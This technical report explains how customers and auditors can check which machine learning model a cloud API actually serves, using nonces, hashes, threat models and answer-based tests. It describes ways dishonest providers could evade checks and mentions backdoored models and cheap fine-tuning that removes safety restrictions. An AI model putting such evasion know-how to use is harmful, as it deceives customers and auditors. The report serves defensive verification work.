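# Challenge-based remote attestation of machine learning models served from cloud platforms: threat model and limitations

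## What it means to attest a hosted model

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer gives another computer evidence about its own state, such as which software it runs. For machine learning models served from the cloud, the evidence concerns which model is running. Customers send requests to the model and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), but they cannot look inside the server. A bank that paid for a particular model, or an auditor that tested one, therefore cannot see directly whether that model is the one replying. In challenge-based attestation, a verifier sends the server a question or a random value that nobody there could have predicted, then checks whether the reply fits the promised model.

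The provider is whoever answers the API request, whether that is the model's developer, a cloud platform or a reseller. The verifier is the customer, auditor or agent who sends the challenge and judges the reply. The reference model is the exact model that the provider promised or the auditor evaluated.

Concern about whether a cloud operator runs the model it was given predates commercial chatbots. *SafetyNets* (2017), an early scheme for checking neural network computations on an untrusted cloud, noted that the operator has a financial incentive to be "lazy" and run a simpler, less accurate model. *VerIDeep* (2018) formalized the customer's position. The customer uploads a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and the cloud then serves some model $f_{\theta'}$. The customer can't read or hash $\theta'$, and can only send inputs $x^*$, collect the outputs $y^* = f_{\theta'}(x^*)$, and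 judge from those pairs whether the two models are the same. This customer has a copy of $\theta$ to compare with, but someone who rents a closed commercial model usually doesn't, and may not even be dealing with the developer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial endpoints that claim to offer well-known models. The audit identified 17 such services in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a fingerprint check of the model's identity.

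### Weights, tokens and hashes

A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights. Inference, which API customers pay for, means running the trained network on new input. A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces of text to which a tokenizer assigns numbers, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The server draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The draw is usually random, so the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which give a verifier much more to compare.

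A provider can change a model without replacing it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, task-specific dataset, and it need not change all the weights. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of parameters, and adapter layers, which are extra modules that attach to a model and leave its core parameters unchanged. Quantisation stores or computes with the weights at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but reduces fidelity by an amount that depends on the model and the method.

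One can identify a model precisely by hashing its files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A provider who publishes the hash of a weights file therefore commits to that file without revealing it, and cannot later pass off a different file as the original. A common variant, the Merkle tree, hashes the file block by block, then combines and hashes the results repeatedly until a single root hash remains. A verifier who holds only the root can then check one block without the rest of the file, given a few intermediate hashes.

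A hash covers only the bytes that went into it. If a provider commits to the base weights and then attaches an adapter, the base file still hashes correctly while the model's answers change. A useful commitment therefore covers everything that shapes the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter together, and the deployment in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) fixes separate hashes for the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. Conversely, an honest provider who repackages the same weights in another file format gets a different hash, and a verifier who compares hashes will see a mismatch.

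### Challenge, evidence, appraisal, decision

The standard vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work into roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence by comparing its claims with known-good reference values, such as the expected hash, and by relying on endorsements, in which a manufacturer typically vouches that the attester can produce trustworthy evidence. The verifier issues an attestation result, which a relying party uses to make a decision, such as whether to send confidential data.

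One party may hold several roles. A customer who checks its own provider is both verifier and relying party, and the provider's server is the attester. When an auditor does the checking and thousands of users depend on the result, the auditor is the verifier and the users are the relying parties. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for this second case, in which the model provider and the auditor do not trust each other and users want to know that they are talking to the model that passed the audit.

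An IETF working-group draft by Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, gives the order of the steps when the verifier starts the exchange:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random value for one-time use that is practically impossible to guess, and sends it with a request for evidence.
2. The attester collects the claims about its state and signs them together with the nonce, using a secret that only its protected measuring component holds.
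3. The verifier checks the signature, the attester's identity and the nonce, and then appraises the claims against the reference values.
4. The relying party applies its own policy to the result and decides.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a provider could record valid evidence, swap the model and keep sending the old evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested this attack in a small experiment on one developer machine, using a software imitation of a TPM (a chip that holds keys and signs statements about what a computer has loaded). A signed statement that had passed under its own nonce failed as expired when replayed under a new one. This protection works only if the verifier's software checks the nonce, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in that check in the reference schemes of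 Project Veraison, a verifier project.

A correct nonce check shows that the attester signed the claims after the verifier chose the nonce, but not when the attester measured them. Birkholz and colleagues point out in the architecture document that the values in the claims may be much older than the signature, and that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. *Trusted Model Environment*, for example, hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in every later attestation. This design is reasonable if the hardware prevents the weights in memory from changing after they are hashed, but it would be worthless on an ordinary server.

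An ordinary API lacks the signing secret in step 2. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that the attester must store and use a private key securely, which implies some hardware assistance. Some hosted models have it. Cohere, for example, documents a customer-side proxy that sends the deployment a nonce and checks the hardware-signed evidence against an approved policy. On a server without such hardware, the provider controls every key, so a signature on "I am running model X" is no better evidence than the provider's word. The verifier then needs a challenge that is hard to answer without the reference model. Such a check follows the RATS pattern of challenge and appraisal but relies on the content of the reply instead of a signature. AI governance guides use "attestation" in a very different sense from both of these. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines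 it as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness or transparency.

This report calls evidence challenge-sealed if it depends on a fresh challenge in such a way that nobody could have prepared it earlier or can replay it later. The term is not standard; the RATS documents use the terms "nonce" and "freshness". It is also unrelated to *Sealed Computation*, a proposal for proving where a computation took place. In that proposal, sealing means encrypting the user's request under two keys, one of them published by a party called the embassy, so that the server cannot read the input without the embassy's help.

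### Possession of the weights

"This API serves model X" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the server has the reference model. A stronger claim is that the reference model produced this particular answer, and the strongest is that it produces every answer the customer receives. It is easy to mistake evidence of a weaker claim for evidence of a stronger one.

The simplest challenge-sealed evidence concerns possession. The verifier picks a random nonce $n$ and sends it. The server computes

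$$r = \text{SHA-256}(n \,\|\, W),$$

where $W$ is the weights file and $\|$ means that one string follows the other, and returns the 32 bytes of $r$. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy of $W$ and compares. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, the file is 140 GB. A disk that delivers 7 GB per second needs 20 seconds to read it, so a correct reply can arrive in something like half a minute if the hashing keeps pace.

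The nonce has to come before the weights inside the brackets. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and carries only a 32-byte internal state from one block to the next. If the weights came first, the server could process $W$ once, save the state, delete all 140 GB and answer every future nonce from the saved state. Hashing the nonce together with a stored hash of $W$ fails in the same way. When the nonce comes first, every step of the calculation depends on it, so the server has to process the whole file again for each challenge.

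Because the verifier needs its own copy of $W$, the method works only for open-weight models or for verifiers whom the developer trusts with the file. A developer could instead compute a list of nonces and correct replies in advance and give it to a customer who wants to check a reseller, though each pair can be used only once. This doesn't help when the developer is the party being checked. The verifier could also ask the server for randomly chosen blocks and check them against a published Merkle root, but every challenge would reveal some of the weights, and these leaks accumulate. *Sable* (2026), a cryptographic proof system for inference, opens random parts of the encoded weights, and a client can reconstruct every weight from about 19,000 proofs. Sable is currently designed for public weights, where this does no harm and anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files. Closed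 weights need a hiding commitment, one that the provider can prove things about without opening it.

If the reply is correct and on time, it cannot be a replay, and somebody computed $r$ from the full file after the verifier chose $n$. It may not have been this server, which could have forwarded the nonce to another machine that holds the file. More importantly, the provider can keep the file on disk while a different model answers the customers. This saves money because disk space for 140 GB costs little, whereas the same weights in 16-bit form occupy two accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. A 4-bit copy takes 35 GB and fits on one. The provider can therefore serve the 4-bit copy with half the accelerators and still pass every challenge by reading the full file from disk, which takes half a minute.

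A shorter deadline does not fix this. If the verifier demands a reply within two seconds, the server must read 70 GB per second, which requires keeping the file in memory. That makes cheating more expensive, but the server can still use a different file to serve requests.

### Use, for one answer and for all of them

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, defines a signed record of a single inference that contains hashes of the model, the request and the response. The draft warns that the model hash does not by itself prove that anyone loaded or ran the model files. The verifier must also examine the program that loads the model and know that this program, unmodified, signed the receipt. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in protected hardware, makes the same point about its own system, which loads weights from disk after the machine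 has booted. Its boot-time attestation therefore has to cover both the expected hash and the code that compares the weights with it.

Evidence that a model was used has to link its weights to the input and the output. *Trusted Model Environment* uses one attestation for the model's hash, another for the private inputs, and a third that ties the model, inputs and system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) to the output. Guan's AEX links the input and output but not the weights. The API issuer signs a statement that a response belongs to a particular request, which exposes tampering by intermediaries, but AEX explicitly does not prove which weights the server used or that no hidden prompt was present. A provider could therefore present a valid weights hash and a valid AEX signature and still have served another model, because nothing connects the hash to the signature.

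The claim "this model produced this answer" also depends on what counts as the same model. Tsyrulnikov notes that a hash identifies the stored files, but quantisation and other run-time optimisations can make the computation differ numerically from what those files would give. A customer who was promised the 16-bit model may regard a 4-bit version made from the same files as a substitution, while the provider may regard it as routine engineering. The provider has to specify the precision in its promise before any check can settle the matter. The verifier also cannot rerun the request and expect the same text. According to the same draft, production inference on accelerators is generally not reproducible bit for bit, so unless a scheme enforces exact arithmetic, the comparison has to allow for small differences. A margin wide enough for ordinary numerical variation may also admit some dishonest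 changes.

A challenge sent as an ordinary prompt tests whichever model answers it, so it gives evidence about the model in use. Extending that evidence from one answer to all answers requires assuming that the server cannot tell challenges from customers' requests. Under that assumption, suppose a provider sends a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of requests to a cheaper model, and the verifier can recognise that model from a single reply. Then $k$ challenges detect the substitution with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and 59 are enough for 95% confidence when $p$ is 5%. The calculation fails if the server can identify challenges, because the provider can then use the genuine model for those alone. *AttestLLM* (2025) considers a similar attacker for models on users' own devices, one who runs the genuine model only for attestation.

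Signed receipts for each answer do not solve the problem, because someone has to hold all of them. Tsyrulnikov says that an unbroken run of sequence numbers does not prove that the provider submitted every receipt, and that a nonce proves freshness only to the party who issued it. An auditor who checks valid receipts a year later can confirm their signatures but cannot tell from the receipts when the provider made them or whether any are missing. The draft points to an outside mechanism for establishing this, such as a public log that countersigns each receipt with an independent timestamp.

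## Listing who could change the model and what they could change

Who might change the model, and how, determines which of these claims a verifier needs. A verifier worried about an intruder in an honest company's storage can accept much weaker evidence than one who suspects the company itself. A threat model lists the parties who could interfere, what each can access, and what each could do with that access.

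The promise comes first, since nobody can call a change a breach without knowing what the provider agreed to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, give a definition that works well as a template. Let $M^*$ be the model the customer contracted for and $S$ whatever actually answers the requests. For each request $x$, both give a probability distribution over complete outputs, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The service has integrity over a set of requests $\mathcal{X}$ if

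$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

The allowance $\epsilon$ covers harmless numerical differences between machines. In the second condition, which concerns the bill, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service used, $\pi$ is the published pricing rule and $c$ is the amount charged. Outputs here include hidden reasoning tokens, the working that some models write before they answer, which the customer pays for but can't see.

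A model name alone doesn't fill in this template. The contract must also specify whether a 4-bit copy falls within $\epsilon$, which system prompt belongs to $M^*$, and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The condition applies to each request separately, so a provider that serves $M^*$ for 99 requests out of 100 and something much worse for the other has broken the promise, even if average quality barely changes.

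### The parties who could interfere

The next step is to trace a request from the customer to the weights and list everyone who handles it. With a developer's own API, the list may include only the developer and the data centre it rents. A reseller adds at least one more party, and possibly several, because resellers buy from each other. Zhou and colleagues put providers and intermediaries in a single class of adversary that can see all prompts, outputs and serving configuration. For attestation it helps to separate them, because they differ in whether they hold the reference model, and that affects which challenges they can answer.

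An intruder who gains write access to the stored weights may want to plant some behaviour, such as writing insecure code in reply to certain requests, or simply to do damage. The intruder can copy the reference file before altering it but doesn't run the server. The server's operator is honest and will hash whatever file is on the disk, so even a plain possession check exposes the alteration. The check stops working if the intruder can also run code, because that code could tamper with the serving program itself despite the operator's honesty. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, that found 91 malicious models that execute code when loaded.

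Intruders may find it easier to attack the software in front of the model. The newsletter Tech Trenches describes two attacks in 2026 on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that passes requests to several model vendors. In March, attackers stole its publishing token and released two malicious versions. The October version stole credentials, including the vendor keys in the gateway's database. The newsletter reports no altered weights, but whoever controls a gateway can send requests to any model without needing the weights.

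A cloud host that runs someone else's model pays for the accelerators and charges by the token, so it profits from any cheaper computation. It holds the reference model, controls the serving software and sees each request before deciding how to answer, so it can pass a possession check with the reference model and still answer other requests with a cheaper one.

A reseller or router has the same motive, but it usually reaches a closed model through an account with the developer or another reseller and has no copy of its own. It can't answer a possession challenge by itself, but it can buy a genuine answer whenever it needs one. Its costs may also be lower than they look. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* summarises an account by Matt Lenhard of sellers who offer leading models at a tenth of the usual price because they obtain the tokens by fraud. They open accounts in bulk for the free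 credits, pay with cards that fail when the bill arrives, or hijack other companies' support chatbots. A seller like this can afford to serve the genuine model, so a very low price is a good reason to run a check but weak evidence of substitution.

The developer always holds the reference model, and may be the only party that does if the model is closed. Besides cost, it has ordinary product reasons to change what it serves, such as speed or a shortage of capacity at busy hours. It can also put new weights behind an old model name, or have auditors evaluate one model while it serves another. Customers have no independent reference to compare with. Zhou and colleagues note that, for a closed model, a customer's statistical tests can only compare the API's current answers with its past ones. These tests can reveal a change, but not whether the first answers came from the right model.

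Finally, an insider, such as an engineer with deployment rights, may change the model out of a grudge or for a bribe. Insiders often have access to the reference model and the serving configuration, and sometimes to signing keys. An insider can leave the stored file untouched and change the program that loads it, so the file check that catches an intruder may miss the change. However, the employer wants to catch the insider and will cooperate with inspections that a dishonest host would refuse. A verifier who already distrusts the whole company can drop the insider from the list, because the company can do everything its engineer can.

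### Changes to the weights

The crudest change is to serve a completely different model under the promised name. A smaller or older model from the same developer is a subtler choice, since it tends to share the original's style. But a customer who runs only one test can miss even an unrelated small model, because the two models may score almost the same on that test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the audit of shadow APIs that Guan cites, compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that one reseller appeared to be serving in its place. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

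Quantisation starts from the promised weights and usually changes the answers much less than substituting a different model does. It breaks the promise only if the agreed precision rules it out.

Fine-tuning and adapters can greatly change one behaviour while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment that used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safety restrictions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A reseller can therefore alter a closed model without ever holding its weights if the developer sells fine-tuning. The same work found that even harmless fine-tuning data weakened the model's safety behaviour. If an auditor tested the original model and customers get a fine-tuned one, the auditor's safety findings may no longer apply.

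A backdoor is a change that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger. On all other inputs, the model can behave almost exactly like the reference model. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{20}$ such sequences, so a verifier who picks challenges without knowing the trigger will practically never include it. Matching responses to any realistic number of challenges therefore can't rule out a backdoor, and the verifier needs evidence that the weights are exactly the reference weights. Even this evidence doesn't help if the backdoor was there before the reference was chosen, because attestation will then correctly confirm that the server runs the backdoored model.

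A provider can apply any of these changes to only some requests, and its choice of requests affects whether the verifier detects them. If it swaps models at busy hours, challenges sent every morning at six will miss the swap. If it gives large customers the genuine model and small ones the substitute, a test from an auditor's well-known account reveals little about what small customers receive, so the auditor should test through ordinary customers' accounts. A provider could also use a cheaper model only for requests that look easy, where it does about as well and few people would complain.

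### Changes that leave the weights alone

Customers can get noticeably worse answers even when the provider serves exactly the right weights. The provider can add instructions to the system prompt, for instance to keep answers short. It can truncate the context, dropping the early part of a long conversation or document before it reaches the model. It can also change the sampling settings, which control how the server draws each token from the model's probabilities.

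Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning the model does before it answers, and lowering it offers the provider the largest savings. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. If a 300-token answer uses 3,000 hidden tokens, halving the hidden tokens removes 1,500 of 3,300 tokens, or about 45% of the generation work, without changing the weights. Under a flat subscription, the provider keeps the savings. Under per-token billing, it also loses revenue and may gain more by generating unnecessary hidden tokens or overstating their number, so the verifier should look for inflated token counts instead of reduced reasoning.

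A server can also return a stored answer that the model gave to an earlier, similar request. A challenge can't reveal that other customers are getting old text, because the challenge is new and the server has to run the model to answer it. Prompt caching is different because the server reuses only intermediate results for a repeated opening passage, and the model still computes the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from late 2024 that detected prompt caching at 8 of 17 commercial API providers. Prompt caching raises privacy questions but shouldn't by itself change which model answers.

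### How much a partial replacement saves

A provider that sends a fraction $p$ of its requests to a model that uses a fraction $r$ as much compute saves a share $p(1-r)$ of its total compute, if all requests take about the same amount of work. For example, sending 10% of requests to a model that uses a fifth as much compute saves $0.1 \times 0.8 = 8\%$.

If compute takes 70% of a provider's revenue, cutting compute costs by 8% raises what is left from 30% to 35.6% of revenue, an increase of almost a fifth. The provider can save more by choosing which requests go to the cheaper model. If the most demanding 10% use 40% of the compute, sending those there saves 32%, though the users who send them are also the most likely to notice.

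As $p$ shrinks, the provider saves proportionally less compute and the verifier needs more challenges to catch it. Under the earlier formula and its assumptions, 29 challenges give a 95% chance of catching a provider that replaces 10% of requests. A provider that replaces 1% saves only 0.8% of its compute, and the verifier needs 299 challenges for the same chance of catching it. Regular testing can therefore make substitution hardly worth the risk for a company with a reputation to lose, even if it can't rule out every case. It deters much less when the seller is anonymous and can reopen under another name.

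### Known cases

The best public evidence of substitution concerns resellers. Zhang and colleagues started from papers at two machine learning conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They followed those APIs' addresses through other public code to find the 17 services. They examined three in depth and requested eight models from each. To identify the model behind each of these 24 endpoints, they used LLMmap, which sends prepared questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models' answers.

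At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and two advertised as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its non-reasoning one. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on endpoints they had set up, it wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, although the test covered only three of the eight models.

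Saving money doesn't explain all of the mismatches. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the promised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The tool may have confused close relatives, or the resellers may have routed requests carelessly. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the tool identified the correct model at all three resellers, yet accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Altered settings, truncated prompts or a substitute that the tool failed to recognise could each cause such a drop, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which did.

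Zhang and colleagues write that a mismatch "does not establish operator intent". A reseller may have bought in good faith from another reseller who cheated. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source relay software with request routing and automatic retries, so a badly configured rule could also send requests to the wrong model. Still, a 9-billion-parameter open model served under the name GPT-5 is unlikely to be an accident, because somebody had to set up that route. Customers can rarely find out who did, since individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper appeared. The results cover only the three services tested. Audits have also found measurable differences between hosts of the same open model, and there too a difference in outputs doesn't show its cause.

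For developers, the best-documented cases are errors and product decisions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints from August and September of that year to three bugs. The first began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until a routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The other two bugs interfered with the choice of tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler fault, could exclude the most probable token.

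Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this, but the stray Thai characters look like an error, since producing them wouldn't save money. The incident matters to a verifier because it shows that an honest provider can also fail to deliver what it promised, and can take weeks to find out. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch the problem. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12, more than two weeks after the faulty deployment.

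A verifier sending challenges from outside would also have had difficulty detecting the misrouting. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it takes 373 independent challenges to have a 95% chance that at least one reaches a wrong server. Challenges sent in a single conversation would not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a hundred challenges in one conversation might all have tested the same server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a clean result on either would have been weak evidence about Anthropic's own API.

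A second wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on them in Fortune on April 14, and Anthropic published its explanation nine days later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
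- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made this happen again on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20.

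Only the second of these involved a bug. The other two were deliberate choices with worse effects than the company expected. Anthropic says it explained the effort change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back, so this was not concealment. But anyone who missed the message got less reasoning under the same model name. Anthropic also says its API and inference systems were unaffected. If so, a check of the weights would have passed throughout those seven weeks. Tests with fixed questions can also miss such changes. LiveNerf, a public tracker, puts the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day. Tech Trenches points out that it sets the effort level itself and so would not detect a new default.

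Some customers allege deliberate changes rather than errors. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026), published in Law360, reports on a proposed class action in a California federal court in which a subscriber alleges that Anthropic cut paying users' access to Claude and made backend decisions that degraded its quality. Anthropic had written in April that it never intentionally degrades its models. A proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity comes closer to alleging silent replacement. *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Perplexity rerouted queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. Neither allegation establishes that a company secretly replaced a model.

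### Matching each change to a claim

The verifier can use both lists to work out how strong a claim to demand. For each change, the table gives the weakest claim that would rule it out and a statement that could be true even if the change had been made. Unless otherwise noted, each change is assumed to affect every request. If a change affects only some requests, the claim has to hold for every answer the customer receives.

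| Change | Weakest claim that excludes it | Could be true despite the change |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters the stored file on an honest server | The server now holds the exact reference file | The file was correct when the provider installed it |
| Different model, including a smaller or older one | The reference model produced this answer | The server holds the reference file |
| Quantised copy | The reference model produced this answer at the agreed precision | The served weights derive from the reference file |
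| Fine-tuning or an added adapter | The exact reference weights, with no undisclosed adapter, produced this answer | The base file matches its published hash |
| Backdoor added after the reference was fixed | The exact reference weights, with no undisclosed adapter, produced this answer | The answers to all challenges so far match |
| Any change to the weights in use, for some requests only | The exact reference model produced every answer | The exact reference model produced this answer |
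| Altered system prompt | The reference model produced this answer under the agreed system prompt | The reference model produced this answer |
| Lower reasoning effort | The reference model produced this answer at the agreed effort | The reference model produced this answer |
| Truncated context | The reference model produced this answer from the customer's complete input | The reference model produced this answer |
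| Different sampling settings | The reference model produced this answer with the agreed settings | The reference model produced this answer |
| Stored answer | The reference model produced this answer after receiving this request | The reference model once produced this text |

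## Testing the model through its answers

Asking a model what it is doesn't verify its identity, because a provider can instruct a substitute to give any name. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes Ox Alpha, a model with no named developer that appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Users made about 300 attempts to get it to identify itself, and none produced a credible answer.

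Counting tokens worked better. APIs usually report each prompt's token count, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently. Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to candidate models, then calculated the difference between Ox Alpha's count and each candidate's. For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, the difference was 75 tokens for both short and long texts, which fits a shared tokenizer plus a hidden system prompt of fixed length. For three unrelated models, the difference was also constant or nearly constant on short prompts, but it varied on longer texts. Three days later, an official announcement confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

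This check requires almost no resources and can expose a model from the wrong family. However, a quantised or fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original tokenizer, and a reseller can rewrite the reported count. To detect those changes, the verifier has to compare the models' answers. This takes six steps: obtain answers from the reference model, choose the challenges, fix the settings, collect replies from the API, measure how much the two sets of answers differ, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a preset threshold.

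### Reference answers and settings

A verifier who can run the reference model gets the strongest comparison, because the reference answers then come from known weights. This is possible for open-weight models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. For a closed model bought through a reseller, the developer's own API can supply the reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested shadow APIs this way. A customer who buys directly from the developer has only the API's earlier answers to compare against, so a test can reveal only changes made since those answers were collected.

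Both sides have to receive the same input and use the same settings, or the test will detect the difference in settings. The verifier fixes the system prompt, the maximum length and the sampling settings, above all the temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The server divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens. A temperature of 0 normally means the server always takes the top token. Gao and colleagues object to audits that use only this setting, because such audits check only the most likely token at each step, while many customers sample from the rest of the distribution too.

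Replies should come from separate requests, spread over the period that the result is supposed to cover. Sending one prompt many times is convenient for the statistics, but the host may store its answer and reuse it, so ten replies may be one reply returned ten times. Fireworks AI, one of the hosts that Gao and colleagues audited, disclosed that it reused stored answers.

### Challenges that magnify small changes

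Most inputs make poor challenges because the reference model and a slightly altered copy answer them identically. *VerIDeep*, the 2018 scheme for customers who upload their own model, shows how to find better ones for image classifiers. Suppose that someone changes the weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta w$. If the change is small, the output for an input $x$ becomes approximately

$$f(W+\Delta w,\,x) \approx f(W,x) + \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\,\Delta w.$$

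The derivative measures how fast each output changes as each weight changes. The verifier doesn't know $\Delta w$ but can choose an $x$ for which the derivatives are large. For example, in a model with a single weight $W$ and output $Wx$, raising the weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 when $x = 1$ and by 1 when $x = 100$.

VerIDeep scores each input by adding up the squares of all these derivatives:

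$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2.$$

VerIDeep starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score $S$, within a limit that keeps the result close to the original. A high score doesn't guarantee a visible change in the model's output, since the effects of several weight changes can cancel out. Some weights also have no effect on a given image because they multiply the output of an inactive neuron, which is zero. VerIDeep therefore selects several images that together activate as many neurons as possible. In a face recognition model, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons under consideration.

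In the experiments, sensitive images detected changes to a model far more often than ordinary ones. One attack altered a traffic-sign model so that it misread stop signs. Two sensitive images detected the change almost every time, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary images. Compressing a different model from 32 to 8 bits per weight was harder to detect. One sensitive image revealed it about half the time, three 95% of the time, and ten 99.96%. These figures assume that the API returns only the most likely label, and detection is easier if it also returns probabilities or runners-up. However, the verifier needs the weights to compute the derivatives and has to make new images after every legitimate update.

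The test images are useful only as long as the provider can't pick them out. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, consider a dishonest provider that tries to recognise test queries and manipulates the results. They set three requirements for the challenges:

- They must look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider has to answer them with the model it actually serves.
- They must be cheap to generate in large numbers, because each user should use a challenge only once. A provider that has seen a challenge can replay the right answer.
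- They must involve enough randomness that the provider can't train a substitute to pass them.

To meet these requirements, PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Adding noise to the code produces a slightly different but natural-looking image. PublicCheck selects the images near the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the model is likely to flip the label. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than ten queries detected every modification they tried, and that generating the challenges took 1 second, compared with 300 for earlier methods. The scheme requires a trusted third party that holds the model and hands out the challenges. Looking natural also doesn't fully protect the challenges, because a provider would search for them with a trained classifier, which may detect patterns that people miss.

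Language models need another method, since nobody can nudge a token by 1% as one nudges a pixel. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model is already undecided between two or more first tokens. They call these border inputs. If only two tokens matter and their logits differ by $\delta$, then at temperature $\tau$ the first token has probability

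$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

At an exact tie, $\delta = 0$ and each token has probability 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights raises the first logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises only to 51.2%, and detecting that would take thousands of replies. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, which can be detected with a handful of replies. Chauvin and colleagues generalize this result by proving that, as the temperature approaches 0, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect if a single token has the top logit, but very easy to detect if two or more tie, for almost any direction in which the weights could move.

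Exact ties should almost never occur, but servers round numbers and don't always compute identical results, so some prompts give varying answers even at temperature 0. B3IT, the paper's method, searches for these prompts by trial and error. On commercial APIs, it sends each single-token prompt three times and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. It failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the reply omits the first token the model generates.

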